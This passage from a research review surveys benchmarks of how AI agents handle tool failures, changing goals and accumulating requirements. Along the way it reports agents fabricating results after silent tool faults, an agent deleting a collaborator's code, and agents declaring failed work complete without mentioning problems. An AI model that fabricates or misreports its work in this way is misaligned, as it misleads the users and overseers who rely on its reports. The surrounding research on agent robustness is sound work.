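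More searching would not have solved most of these problems. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71% of the agent's unhelpful calls came after it had found a tool that would have helped. Liu and colleagues also told agents to continue whenever they stopped with a wrong answer, but most models gained less than five percentage points, even with up to five such prompts.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning agents about tool failures helps them complete tasks. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and uses faults that are either loud or silent, and either transient or permanent. The researchers ran the tasks with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of possible tool failures and outlined how to recover. The table shows success rates for four of the nine models tested, averaged over the four combinations of faults.

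| Model | No fault | Fault, ordinary prompt | Fault, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 31% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 31% | 41% |

Most of Gemini's gain was on silent faults. With the warning, its success rate rose from 7% to 43% for transient silent faults and from 9% to 34% for permanent ones. Gemini could evidently detect many of the wrong values but often didn't check for them without the warning. Even with the warning, the models' average recovery rate was 37 points lower for silent faults than for loud ones.

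In Kraishan's study, by contrast, telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result made no clear difference to how often they noticed faults. Zhu and colleagues' warning was more specific and included recovery strategies, which might explain its larger effect, although the models and tasks also differed. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only for tasks with faults, so their results don't show whether it would make agents distrust working tools. Fu and colleagues saw a similar problem in their cooking tasks, where a warning lowered success when the guidance was correct.

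### When the reliable tool changes

A tool may also work for an hour and then stop. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the paper's main test, an agent schedules meetings over 90 turns using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group works at a time. The agent can see when a call fails, but it gets no notice that the working group has changed or which group works now.

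Ye used matched continuations to isolate the effect of a change. Ye saved each session at turn 40 and continued it in three ways: the same group kept working, an earlier group returned, or a new group took over. The table compares the first and third.

| Model | Turns completed with no change | Turns completed after a switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
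| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 performed best because it usually called several groups in the same turn, including the one that worked. It did this even when nothing had changed, which uses extra calls but protects the agent when a tool stops working. The other models more often settled into a fixed routine that left out the working group.

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, penalises those extra calls. It is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every turn. GPT-5.5 therefore averaged 0.14, despite its high completion rate.

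Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from making fewer unnecessary calls, since it already completed most turns. The instruction made little difference to MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32), so the weaker models may need the harness to track which tools are working.

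### Does the fault, the model or the harness matter most?

Most of these studies choose their own mix of faults, but Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on problems that people had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They used a language model to label each thread by the kind of failure it described, if any, and how long the failure lasted.

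The mix of faults was based on the 13,824 threads with a clear failure and duration. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Permanent faults made up 91% and transient ones less than 1%. People are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening, so Iannillo and colleagues describe the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday failure rates. The mix also contains no shortened results, which caused the most fabrication in RetryRealistic.

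Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults from this mix. The experiment covered 25 tasks, two models and three harnesses. The researchers ran every combination three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults.

Faults lowered the average task-completion score, which a language model assigned, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished 420 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than unfinished runs. Some of the loss may have been unavoidable, because each task used the tools of a single server and a permanent fault could have left the agent with no other source for the data.

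A few high scores were also misleading. In one run, an agent converted all the units from memory without using the tools and scored 9.3 for task completion. Such an answer may be right, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle a broken tool.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b tolerated faults no better than the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores. The estimated difference between their shares was −0.009, but the 95% interval, from −0.39 to 0.37, is wide enough that either model could have a real advantage. The comparison covers only these two models, so it can't show whether larger models in general handle faults better.

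Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models from several developers. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults but only 5 points in recovery from faults. This suggests that larger models recover somewhat better, but the pattern is rough because the models differed in more than size.

The evidence on harnesses is also uncertain. In the MCP-Injector experiment, faults cost agents using the LangChain harness about 4.3 points, and agents using the other two lost nearly a point more. But agents using one of those two made many more tool calls and met 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so their larger loss doesn't show that the harness handles faults worse.

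Sethi and colleagues give clearer evidence that the harness's instructions matter. They found that the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks had no instructions for handling a failed tool. When they added an instruction to their own prompt requiring the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, misleading responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "failed" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore doesn't show whether the instruction also makes models report failure when retrieval has succeeded.

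RetryRealistic allows the most direct comparison of faults and models. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of model explained 3.8%. Most of the variation came from other things, such as the task, chance or particular combinations of model and fault. Recovery rates ranged from 19% to 68% across models. Together, the results suggest that how a fault looks to the agent strongly affects whether an agent that fails admits it or fabricates a result, while recovery depends heavily on the model and on whether there is another way to complete the task. No study here compares harnesses while holding the number of faults fixed, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the harness.

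Some newer models handle obvious tool failures well. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of situations in which an agent should not act, includes examples where a tool required for the task has been removed. In these examples, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash invented results or used an unsuitable tool without telling the user.

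Silent faults still mislead frontier models. Yang and colleagues repeated their search test on a smaller set of questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each model adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers. The four models adopted the false answer 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

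## Goals and workspaces that change partway through a task

Information can be correct when an agent reads it but out of date when the agent uses it. In the office task, the Oak Room was free at step 5, but a burst pipe might close it after step 6. The agent's booking would then be useless, even though no tool failed and the agent made no mistake. The manager might also change the request while the agent is ordering lunch, or a colleague might edit the sign-up sheet.

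Changes partway through a task are difficult because the agent already has half-finished work that depends on the old state. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different problem, changes between tasks. Agents averaged 39.6% accuracy on successive versions of the same workflows, codebases and user preferences, and each version stayed fixed while an agent worked on it.

### Separating a change from an ordinary failure

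An agent that fails the office task after the pipe bursts might have failed even without the burst. Comparing many runs with and without the burst pipe helps, but separate runs already differ before the pipe bursts. For example, one agent may have sent the invitations while another is still reading the price list.

Matched continuations remove that difference because both, one with the change and one without, start from the same saved history, files and tools. Any difference in outcome must then come from the change or from chance.

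A model can act differently from the same starting point, so a continuation with the change and one without it will sometimes end differently even if the change has no effect. If it has none, each would be the only one to succeed about equally often. The tester should therefore count both the cases where only the continuation with the change succeeded and the cases where only the other did.

### Twelve kinds of change

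Huang and colleagues applied this method in SWE-Shift, which they released in October 2026. They used coding tasks from 17 software projects to build 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What happens during the run |
|---|---|
| User's code | A user adds valid code where the agent is editing |
| User's interface | A user changes an interface or data format |
| Direct collaborator | A colleague changes the target code or something it uses directly |
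| Indirect collaborator | A colleague changes code that the target depends on indirectly |
| Runtime and resources | A process, port, lock or cache changes |
| Tool and session | A tool's permissions or format change, so earlier calls no longer work |
| External effects | An operation's real outcome differs from what its response suggests |
| Disclosure | A hidden constraint becomes visible |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief or fix |
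| Goal revision | An authorised update replaces the goal |
| Stale evidence | A result describes an earlier state |
| Misbound evidence | A result belongs to another request, branch or session |

A revised goal replaces the old one, so the agent doesn't have to choose between two instructions that are both in force.

The researchers checked that each change mattered and left the task solvable, that a repair based on the old state failed, and that two different correct repairs passed. With nine possible change points per scenario, there are 1,080 pairs of continuations for each of the 17 systems (a model together with its harness) tested.

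### Paired success and retention

Each pair scores 1 if the agent succeeds in both the undisturbed continuation and the changed one, and 0 otherwise. The paired success rate is the average of these scores over all scenarios and change points, with equal weight for each kind of change. An agent also gets credit if it correctly finishes the task before the change can arrive.

Among the tasks the agent completes when nothing changes, the retention rate is the share it also completes after the change. The rate excludes the credit for finishing early.

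GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of changed ones, and its paired success rate was 20.34%. Its retention rate was 20.34 / 67.35 = 30.20%. Huang and colleagues report the same figure, so early finishes must have added almost nothing to its paired score. The three success rates also determine how often it succeeded in both continuations, only the undisturbed one, only the changed one, or neither.

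| | Succeeds after the change | Fails after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds undisturbed | 20.34% | 47.01% | 67.35% |
| Fails undisturbed | 4.45% | 28.20% | 32.65% |
| Total | 24.79% | 75.21% | 100% |

In 47.01% of pairs, Astra succeeded without the change but failed with it. The reverse happened in 4.45% of pairs, for a net loss of 42.56 percentage points. If only chance were involved, the two percentages would be about equal, so the changes clearly lowered Astra's success as the benchmark measures it.

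The retention rate somewhat overstates the damage, because a second undisturbed continuation would also fail in some scenarios where the first succeeded. It would retain 67.35% of the first's successes on average if Astra had the same 67.35% chance of success in every scenario, and all of them if Astra always succeeded in some scenarios and always failed in the rest. The retention rate of 30.20% should therefore be compared with a figure between 67% and 100%. Running a second undisturbed continuation from each saved state would show where in that range the figure lies, but the researchers did not control for this randomness.

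All 17 systems did worse after a change. The table shows six of them.

| System | Undisturbed | After a change | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 8.83% | 29.15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
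| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 0.90% | 6.02% |

Retention is a poor way to rank these systems. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest retention of the 17, but it succeeded in only a fifth of scenarios when undisturbed, and those were probably the easier ones. The setups also differed, with the OpenAI and Anthropic models running in their companies' own coding apps at very high reasoning effort and the open-weight models limited to 4,096 tokens per response.

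### Which changes were hardest, and when

No system achieved any paired success on tool and session changes or on stale evidence. Sixteen of the 17 systems also scored zero on runtime changes, and the other, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 0.60%. Thirteen systems scored zero on disclosures, although Claude Fable 5.1 reached 16.20% and Astra 14.90%.

Some systems handled changes to the code much better. Kimi-K3 had a paired success rate of 63.50% when a user added code where it was editing, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 60.80%. When a collaborator changed an indirect dependency, Astra reached 57.30% and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.30%. These changes appear in files that a coding agent is likely to read anyway. The agent has to make a separate query to discover that a session has changed or a test result is out of date, which may partly explain why those changes were harder.

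However, paired success is also zero if the agent fails without the change. Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 scenarios run with GPT-5.6 Sol, two for each kind of change. In all four scenarios with tool or session changes or stale evidence, the agent also failed when it continued without the change. Four scenarios with one model can't explain the 17 zeros, but they show that a zero doesn't always mean that the change caused the failure.

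The timing of a change mattered most for the strongest systems. Astra's paired success was 20.05 points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions than at one of the first three. The drop was 15.43 points for Claude Fable 5.1, 12.53 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.93 for Claude Opus 5. A late change leaves more finished work to revise and a longer history based on the old state, and the test can't separate these two effects. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. The largest reported gain was 2.97 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash, but the paper gives no margins of error, so gains this small may be noise.

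### When the tests pass but the work is wrong

In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to change Django, a framework for building websites, to simplify database updates that add an index and then remove it, since the two steps cancel out. During the run, a collaborator added an interface that controls when such steps may be combined. The agent first used the interface, then deleted it and wrote its own comparison of the names. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the interface, but a separate check found that the collaborator's interface was missing.

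The same model lost someone else's change less directly in Fluentd, a program that collects log data. During the run, a new worker process replaced the old one, and code was added to reject confirmations from the old worker. The agent fixed the timing bug it had been given and passed the original test, but its program accepted a confirmation from the old worker.

An agent made a narrower mistake after a goal revision in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original request was to turn off the search for duplicate code when a threshold was zero. The revised request added that the program shouldn't read or process the files in that case. The agent added an early exit to the function that reads files, but another part of the program still ran the comparison. The agent also failed when it continued without the revision, so the failure can't be attributed to the revision.

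### Notices, fresh starts and larger budgets

An agent may fail after a change because it doesn't know about the change, can't see the new state, or is misled by its old history. Huang and colleagues addressed these problems in turn in five systems. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also gave it a read-only view of the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change.

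The three additions together raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 points. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, including 5.50 points for MiniMax-M2.7. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a wrong solution in the context affects a model's next attempt. But the agents already had a view of the current state when the old dialogue was removed, so the result doesn't show that removing it would help on its own.

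The final scores ranged from 10.89% to 17.54%. Undisturbed success limits these scores, because paired success can't exceed it except through the credit for early finishes. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, succeeded undisturbed in only 13.17% of cases in the main test, and its final score was at least 10.89%. If the additions didn't affect its undisturbed success, they recovered most of the success it had lost to the changes.

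Each continuation normally had a budget of one million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote after the split. Each doubling of that budget, up to four million tokens, added between 0.79 and 2.67 points, but going from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total. Most of the remaining failures therefore didn't come from a lack of tokens.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

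Both continuations in SWE-Shift must complete the task, preserve valid work and avoid prohibited effects, but the changed continuation must also pass checks on recovery and fresh evidence. For example, the agent must look at the current state after the change and before its first edit. Success requires every check to pass, so an agent that edits first would fail even if it then looked and corrected everything.

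In the small sample of 24 detailed records, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 11 of the undisturbed continuations and four of the changed ones. In all seven scenarios where it succeeded only without the change, it failed the changed continuation on a check for preserving existing work. Both continuations include that check, though a change often adds work that the agent must preserve. Dropping the extra checks would therefore not have turned any of the seven failures into passes.

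The checks on the task itself passed in five of those seven scenarios, so ordinary tests would have shown a much smaller gap. The preservation checks can also be strict. In one case, the agent made the requested change to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but failed partly because it edited a test file outside the permitted scope. Some developers would have welcomed the extra test. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped build and audit these 24 scenarios, so they may not be typical of the other 96.

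In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary task tests and found much smaller losses for the strongest models. In their experiment, a simulated user edits the code while the agent is repairing it. The edit looks plausible but conflicts with the task, and the user tries to apply it up to three times. The researchers compared independent runs with and without the edits on 200 tasks.

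| Model | Without edits | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Nine models lost an average of 7.7 points. Two controls suggest that the conflict in the code caused the loss. Harmless edits changed the success of seven models by only 0.1 points on average, and messages without an edit changed the success of four models by −2 to +3 points. Announcing a conflicting edit didn't reliably help.

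The strongest models held up less well on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger coding jobs, Claude Opus 4.8 lost ten points and GPT-5.5 lost eight. These estimates are rough because each model attempted every task only twice per condition.

The two benchmarks also require opposite responses. In SWE-Touch, the agent has to override the user's edit, but it left the conflicting code in place in 63.3% of the failures on tasks it had otherwise solved. In the Django scenario, the agent had to keep the collaborator's code but deleted it. An agent would do badly on SWE-Touch if it always deferred to other people's edits, and on much of SWE-Shift if it always reverted them, so it has to work out which parts of an edit are compatible with its task.

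Astra's loss of 42.56 points is real under SWE-Shift's rules, but it doesn't predict how much less often agents would succeed in an ordinary project. Every scenario contains one change that the researchers designed to matter, and the 12 kinds of change count equally, however common each one is. The 120 scenarios also share only 23 starting codebases. *DynaWeave* (2026) uses existing static tasks to generate mid-task events and rules for checking them, which could make a wider range of tests practical.

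### When the user corrects a request

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites. The user added a missing detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. By default, the interruption came at 60% of the length of an earlier uninterrupted run.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks when it received an added detail partway through, compared with 22 when it never received the detail. The difference shows that the agent used the new information, but not whether the interruption hurt its performance. Testing that would require a comparison with an agent that had the full request from the start.

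In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for the old route. In the successful run, it updated the form and recalculated both routes.

Unlike the strongest systems in SWE-Shift, Opus did better when the interruption came later, completing 47% of tasks when the detail arrived 20% of the way through and 57% when it arrived at 80%. These messages supplied missing information and left the work already done intact, so a late message probably did less harm than a late change to a codebase. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse with late interruptions, but their table shows identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions. At least one set of figures is probably a copying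 error, which weakens that conclusion.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

Most of these tests pause the environment while the agent thinks, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps it running. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and shopping. Messages and other events arrive on their own schedule, even while the model is generating text.

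In one scenario from *SCLATE* (2026), the agent puts four products in a shopping cart, creates a party in the calendar and asks a friend, Kaida, to confirm. Kaida replies that she wants only items under $13 and the party on a Saturday. Another person emails the same request as a distraction. The agent must remove three products, move the party, check out and report the new total. Only three of 15 combinations of harness and model succeeded.

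A program checks every action that changes the phone's contents against a list of required actions. The agent can read without limit, but it fails if it makes an extra change or misses a required one. The program's results matched human labels 98% of the time on 450 runs.

The table shows scores for three groups of scenarios. Execution scenarios require a long series of actions, adaptability scenarios require the agent to respond to a new event, and time scenarios have deadlines.

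| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

All five models scored lower on adaptability than on execution, but the two were tested on different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the new events. The comparison between reasoning levels is more direct. More reasoning helped GPT-5 respond to events but made it miss deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was generating text, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4% on the time scenarios, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore caused many of the failures, but both models still failed most of these scenarios when generation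 time didn't count.

These scores describe models from 2025. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from 30 September of that year.

### A game with shifting rules

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of change in a simple game. The agent has to collect three pieces of a key on a grid and leave through a door within a fixed number of steps, such as 200. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and up to a fifth of what it sees may be wrong. Some squares follow rules it has to discover by trying them.

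The game also changes during play. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" setting can alter how reliable moves are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the agent jumps to a fixed square. At step 100, the agent's own abilities worsen, so its moves fail more often and looking around uses more energy. The table shows how often each model won, with 50 games per grid size.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
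|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with the size of the grid. But with 50 games, most of these scores have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so chance could account for much of the reordering. Luck also affects whether an agent can win, because the standard map has only two loose pieces of the key. The agent has to get the third from a square with a hidden rule, which works at most half the time, or find it in a concealed square.

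The wins are weaker evidence of adaptation than the design suggests, because an agent could often win before the later changes arrived. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models averaged 23 to 43 steps in the games they won, so many of those games probably ended before the first jump at step 50. GPT-5 mini's average of 23 steps was too short to reach even the first weather change. On the largest grid, the averages were still below 100 steps, the point at which the agent's abilities change.

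The researchers also varied the strength of a single disturbance with the others switched off. More disruption didn't always lower the success rate. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it jumped to the fixed square every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps freed it from dead ends. But each setting had only five games, so one game's result could change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

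## Requirements that build up over many requests

SWE-Shift, the coding benchmark with 12 kinds of change, interrupts an agent once. People who work with an agent for days usually make many requests, and the agent has to meet each new one while still meeting most of the earlier ones. Suppose the manager reads the report on the training day and asks for name badges, then for vegetarian lunches for those who want them, then for a second session in June. The agent now has to organise the new session without losing the badges or the lunches. Mistakes can pile up, as they did in the documents that models edited repeatedly, and the number of requirements also grows.

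Early choices also constrain later work. An agent that recorded only "24 attending" met the first request, but it has to go back for the names before it can print badges. In software, an early decision about how to store data can affect every feature added later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which programs grow over a series of requests, makes agents extend their own code because giving them a reference solution between requests would remove the effects of their earlier decisions.

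### When the user's wishes change during a conversation

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turn an ordinary test question into a conversation by working backwards. The last message brings the user to the original task, so the original answer or test suite can still score the result. The earlier messages lead up to it through three kinds of change:

- In a revelation, the user adds a detail, such as being vegan when looking for a restaurant.
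- In a revision, the user changes a detail, such as the location from New York to Brooklyn.
- In a task switch, the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant.

A language model generates the details that the user later revises and the tasks that the user later leaves. This approach extends *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban, Neville and two colleagues split a request into pieces and revealed them over several messages.

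Each conversation in the main test contained six changes, two of each kind. The table shows accuracy on the original task alone and at the end of the conversation.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
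| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

Three other models fell to 0% on the software bugs, but those scores are weak evidence of whether the models understood the user. GPT-5.1, one of the three, often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200. With only 50 software tasks, GPT-5.5's loss of six points amounts to three tasks.

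Task switches lowered accuracy the most in maths. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 87.5% after two switches, compared with 97% after two revisions and 96% after two revelations. In the search tasks, revelations alone lowered its score to 46%, below the 57% it scored with all three kinds of change combined. With 100 questions, some of that difference may be due to chance.

A model can fail here because it loses track of the user's current request, or because older messages interfere with carrying out a request it has tracked correctly. Tack and colleagues tested this by restating the full current request in every message. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the original task alone. Failure to track the request therefore seems to explain about two thirds of the drop in accuracy in that test.

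Only the last task counts towards the score, so an agent could do badly on every earlier request and still pass. A test has to keep checking earlier work to show whether it survives.

### A hundred changes to one web service

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a small web service that stores records, then change it in response to 100 further requests. One service stored coffee batches and customer subscriptions. The first change request was to add a field for how customers want their coffee ground, rename the weight field and add a way to count the batches, among other things.

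A program generates the requests' contents and the matching tests, so no person or language model has to write the tests. The tests call the running service and check its replies, so the agent can implement the service in any way. The agent can't see the tests, which grow from 20 to 30 at the start to more than 100 after 20 to 30 rounds of changes. In the basic version, the run ends the first time any test fails.

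GLM-5, the best of the seven open-weight models, lasted an average of 6.2 turns with Mini-SWE, a simple harness, counting the initial build as one turn. It lasted 4.5 turns with another harness, OpenCode.

Sobal and colleagues then let agents retry each failed turn up to twice, with a detailed report of what had gone wrong. GLM-5 now lasted 57.0 turns with OpenCode. If every turn had the same chance of passing, that chance would have risen from about 82% to just under 99%.

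The detail in the reports accounted for most of this gain. When the researchers told agents only that something had failed, GLM-5 lasted 10.7 turns, and Qwen3.5-122B fell from 39.4 turns to 2.8. But the detailed reports came from the same hidden tests that decided whether the agent passed, and they named the exact request that had failed and the reply the test expected. Few users could supply that, so 57 turns is closer to what an agent can do with help from an excellent tester.

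The harness also affected how long agents lasted. With feedback, GLM-5 lasted only 15.1 turns in Mini-SWE, although Mini-SWE had been the better harness without feedback. When agents had up to ten retries per turn, technical problems became a more common cause of failure. Some agents tried to restart their web service with a command so broad that it also shut down their own harness.

Many of the coding failures were small. Agents often allowed empty values in fields where the instructions prohibited them. One agent correctly renamed "Subscription" to "MealPlan" but also renamed a field that should have stayed the same. Another limited an activity field to "walk", "play", "feed" and "groom", although nobody had asked for a limit. Any of these mistakes can end a run, so the turn count measures how long a service stays free of detected errors, though the service could remain useful for much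 longer.

### New features, repairs and breakage

Stopping at the first unrepaired failure also hides what would have happened next. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) continue past such failures and record the result for each requirement separately. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks of two to eight stages each, based on 34 existing software projects.

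One task extends the drawing program Excalidraw. The user first asks for a menu with options for creating connected shapes. In later requests, the user asks for the connected shapes themselves, connectors that follow a dragged shape, a way to change a shape's type, and blurring and clipping effects. At each stage, tests check the new feature, all the earlier ones and the program's original behaviour.

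The researchers ran 12 models in three ways. The user gave all the requirements at the start, gave them one stage at a time, or gave them in stages and also reported failures, with the agent allowed up to two corrections per stage. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

| Model | All at the start | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
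| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Agents in FeatureLoop did better when they received the requirements in stages. This seems to contradict the results of Tack and colleagues, but the user in FeatureLoop never withdraws a requirement or leaves a task, and each new request gives the agent another turn to work on the program. Each request also indirectly tells the agent what is still missing, because the evaluator leaves out anything the agent has already built. The result therefore doesn't show that revealing requirements slowly is better in itself.

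The records separate failures on new work from breakage of old work. When a request contained information that the user hadn't given before, agents built the new feature correctly on their first response in 77.3% of cases. Of the requirements that had already passed and were tested again, 11.4% later failed. Agents therefore failed at new work more often than they broke old work, but they broke old work often enough to matter in a task with several features to preserve.

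Agents were weakest at making repairs. Only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections. Even when an agent fixed the requirement the user had complained about, another requirement was still failing in 20.9% of cases.

Models with the same final score could differ in these respects. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of the tasks with failure reports, but V4 repaired about twice as large a share of its failed stages as V4.1 did, and V4.1 kept more of its working features intact.

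Feng and colleagues also found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had not checked what the user would actually do, or had tested an internal component or a stand-in instead. For example, a function for merging data might pass the agent's own test while the live service still uses the old code.

### Why whole tasks rarely pass

Some benchmarks count a task as solved only if the agent passes every request in it. If an agent has the same independent chance p of passing each of ten requests, its chance of passing them all is p^10.

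| Success per request | All ten pass |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |

An agent that handles 90% of requests correctly would therefore fail about two thirds of the tasks. As with pass^k, the score is higher if the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. An agent that handles every request correctly in half of the tasks and 80% of requests in the other half also averages 90%, but it completes 55% of the tasks.

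*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses this kind of scoring for 69 programming tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a whole request with two to four hours of working time, and the agent always continues from its own code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then updates it version by version to 5.5. The researchers ran each model four times per task.

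| Model | Steps passed | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% |

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any of the nine models. The low scores are partly due to the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if every step succeeds. But Opus 5.5 solved far more tasks than its step score of 56.8% would suggest. The median task has eight steps, and an agent with an independent 56.8% chance on each would complete all eight only 1% of the time. Opus 5.5's successful steps must therefore be concentrated in certain runs.

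A step can fail even when the software works correctly. In the 18 optimisation tasks, the agent has to speed up a library by more than the researchers' own solution does, without changing the library's output. In 88.2% of the failed optimisation steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow. In the other tasks, most of the tests cover earlier features as well as new ones, but each step gets a single pass or fail, so it's impossible to tell from the score how often agents broke earlier features.

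In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a task about laying out web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included only two such cases, compared with 22 in the hidden tests.

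### Length, inherited code or harder requests?

In Multi-step SWE, agents passed 40.7% of the steps in the first fifth of a task and 27.8% in the last fifth. They passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad code from one step may ruin the next, but these figures alone don't establish that.

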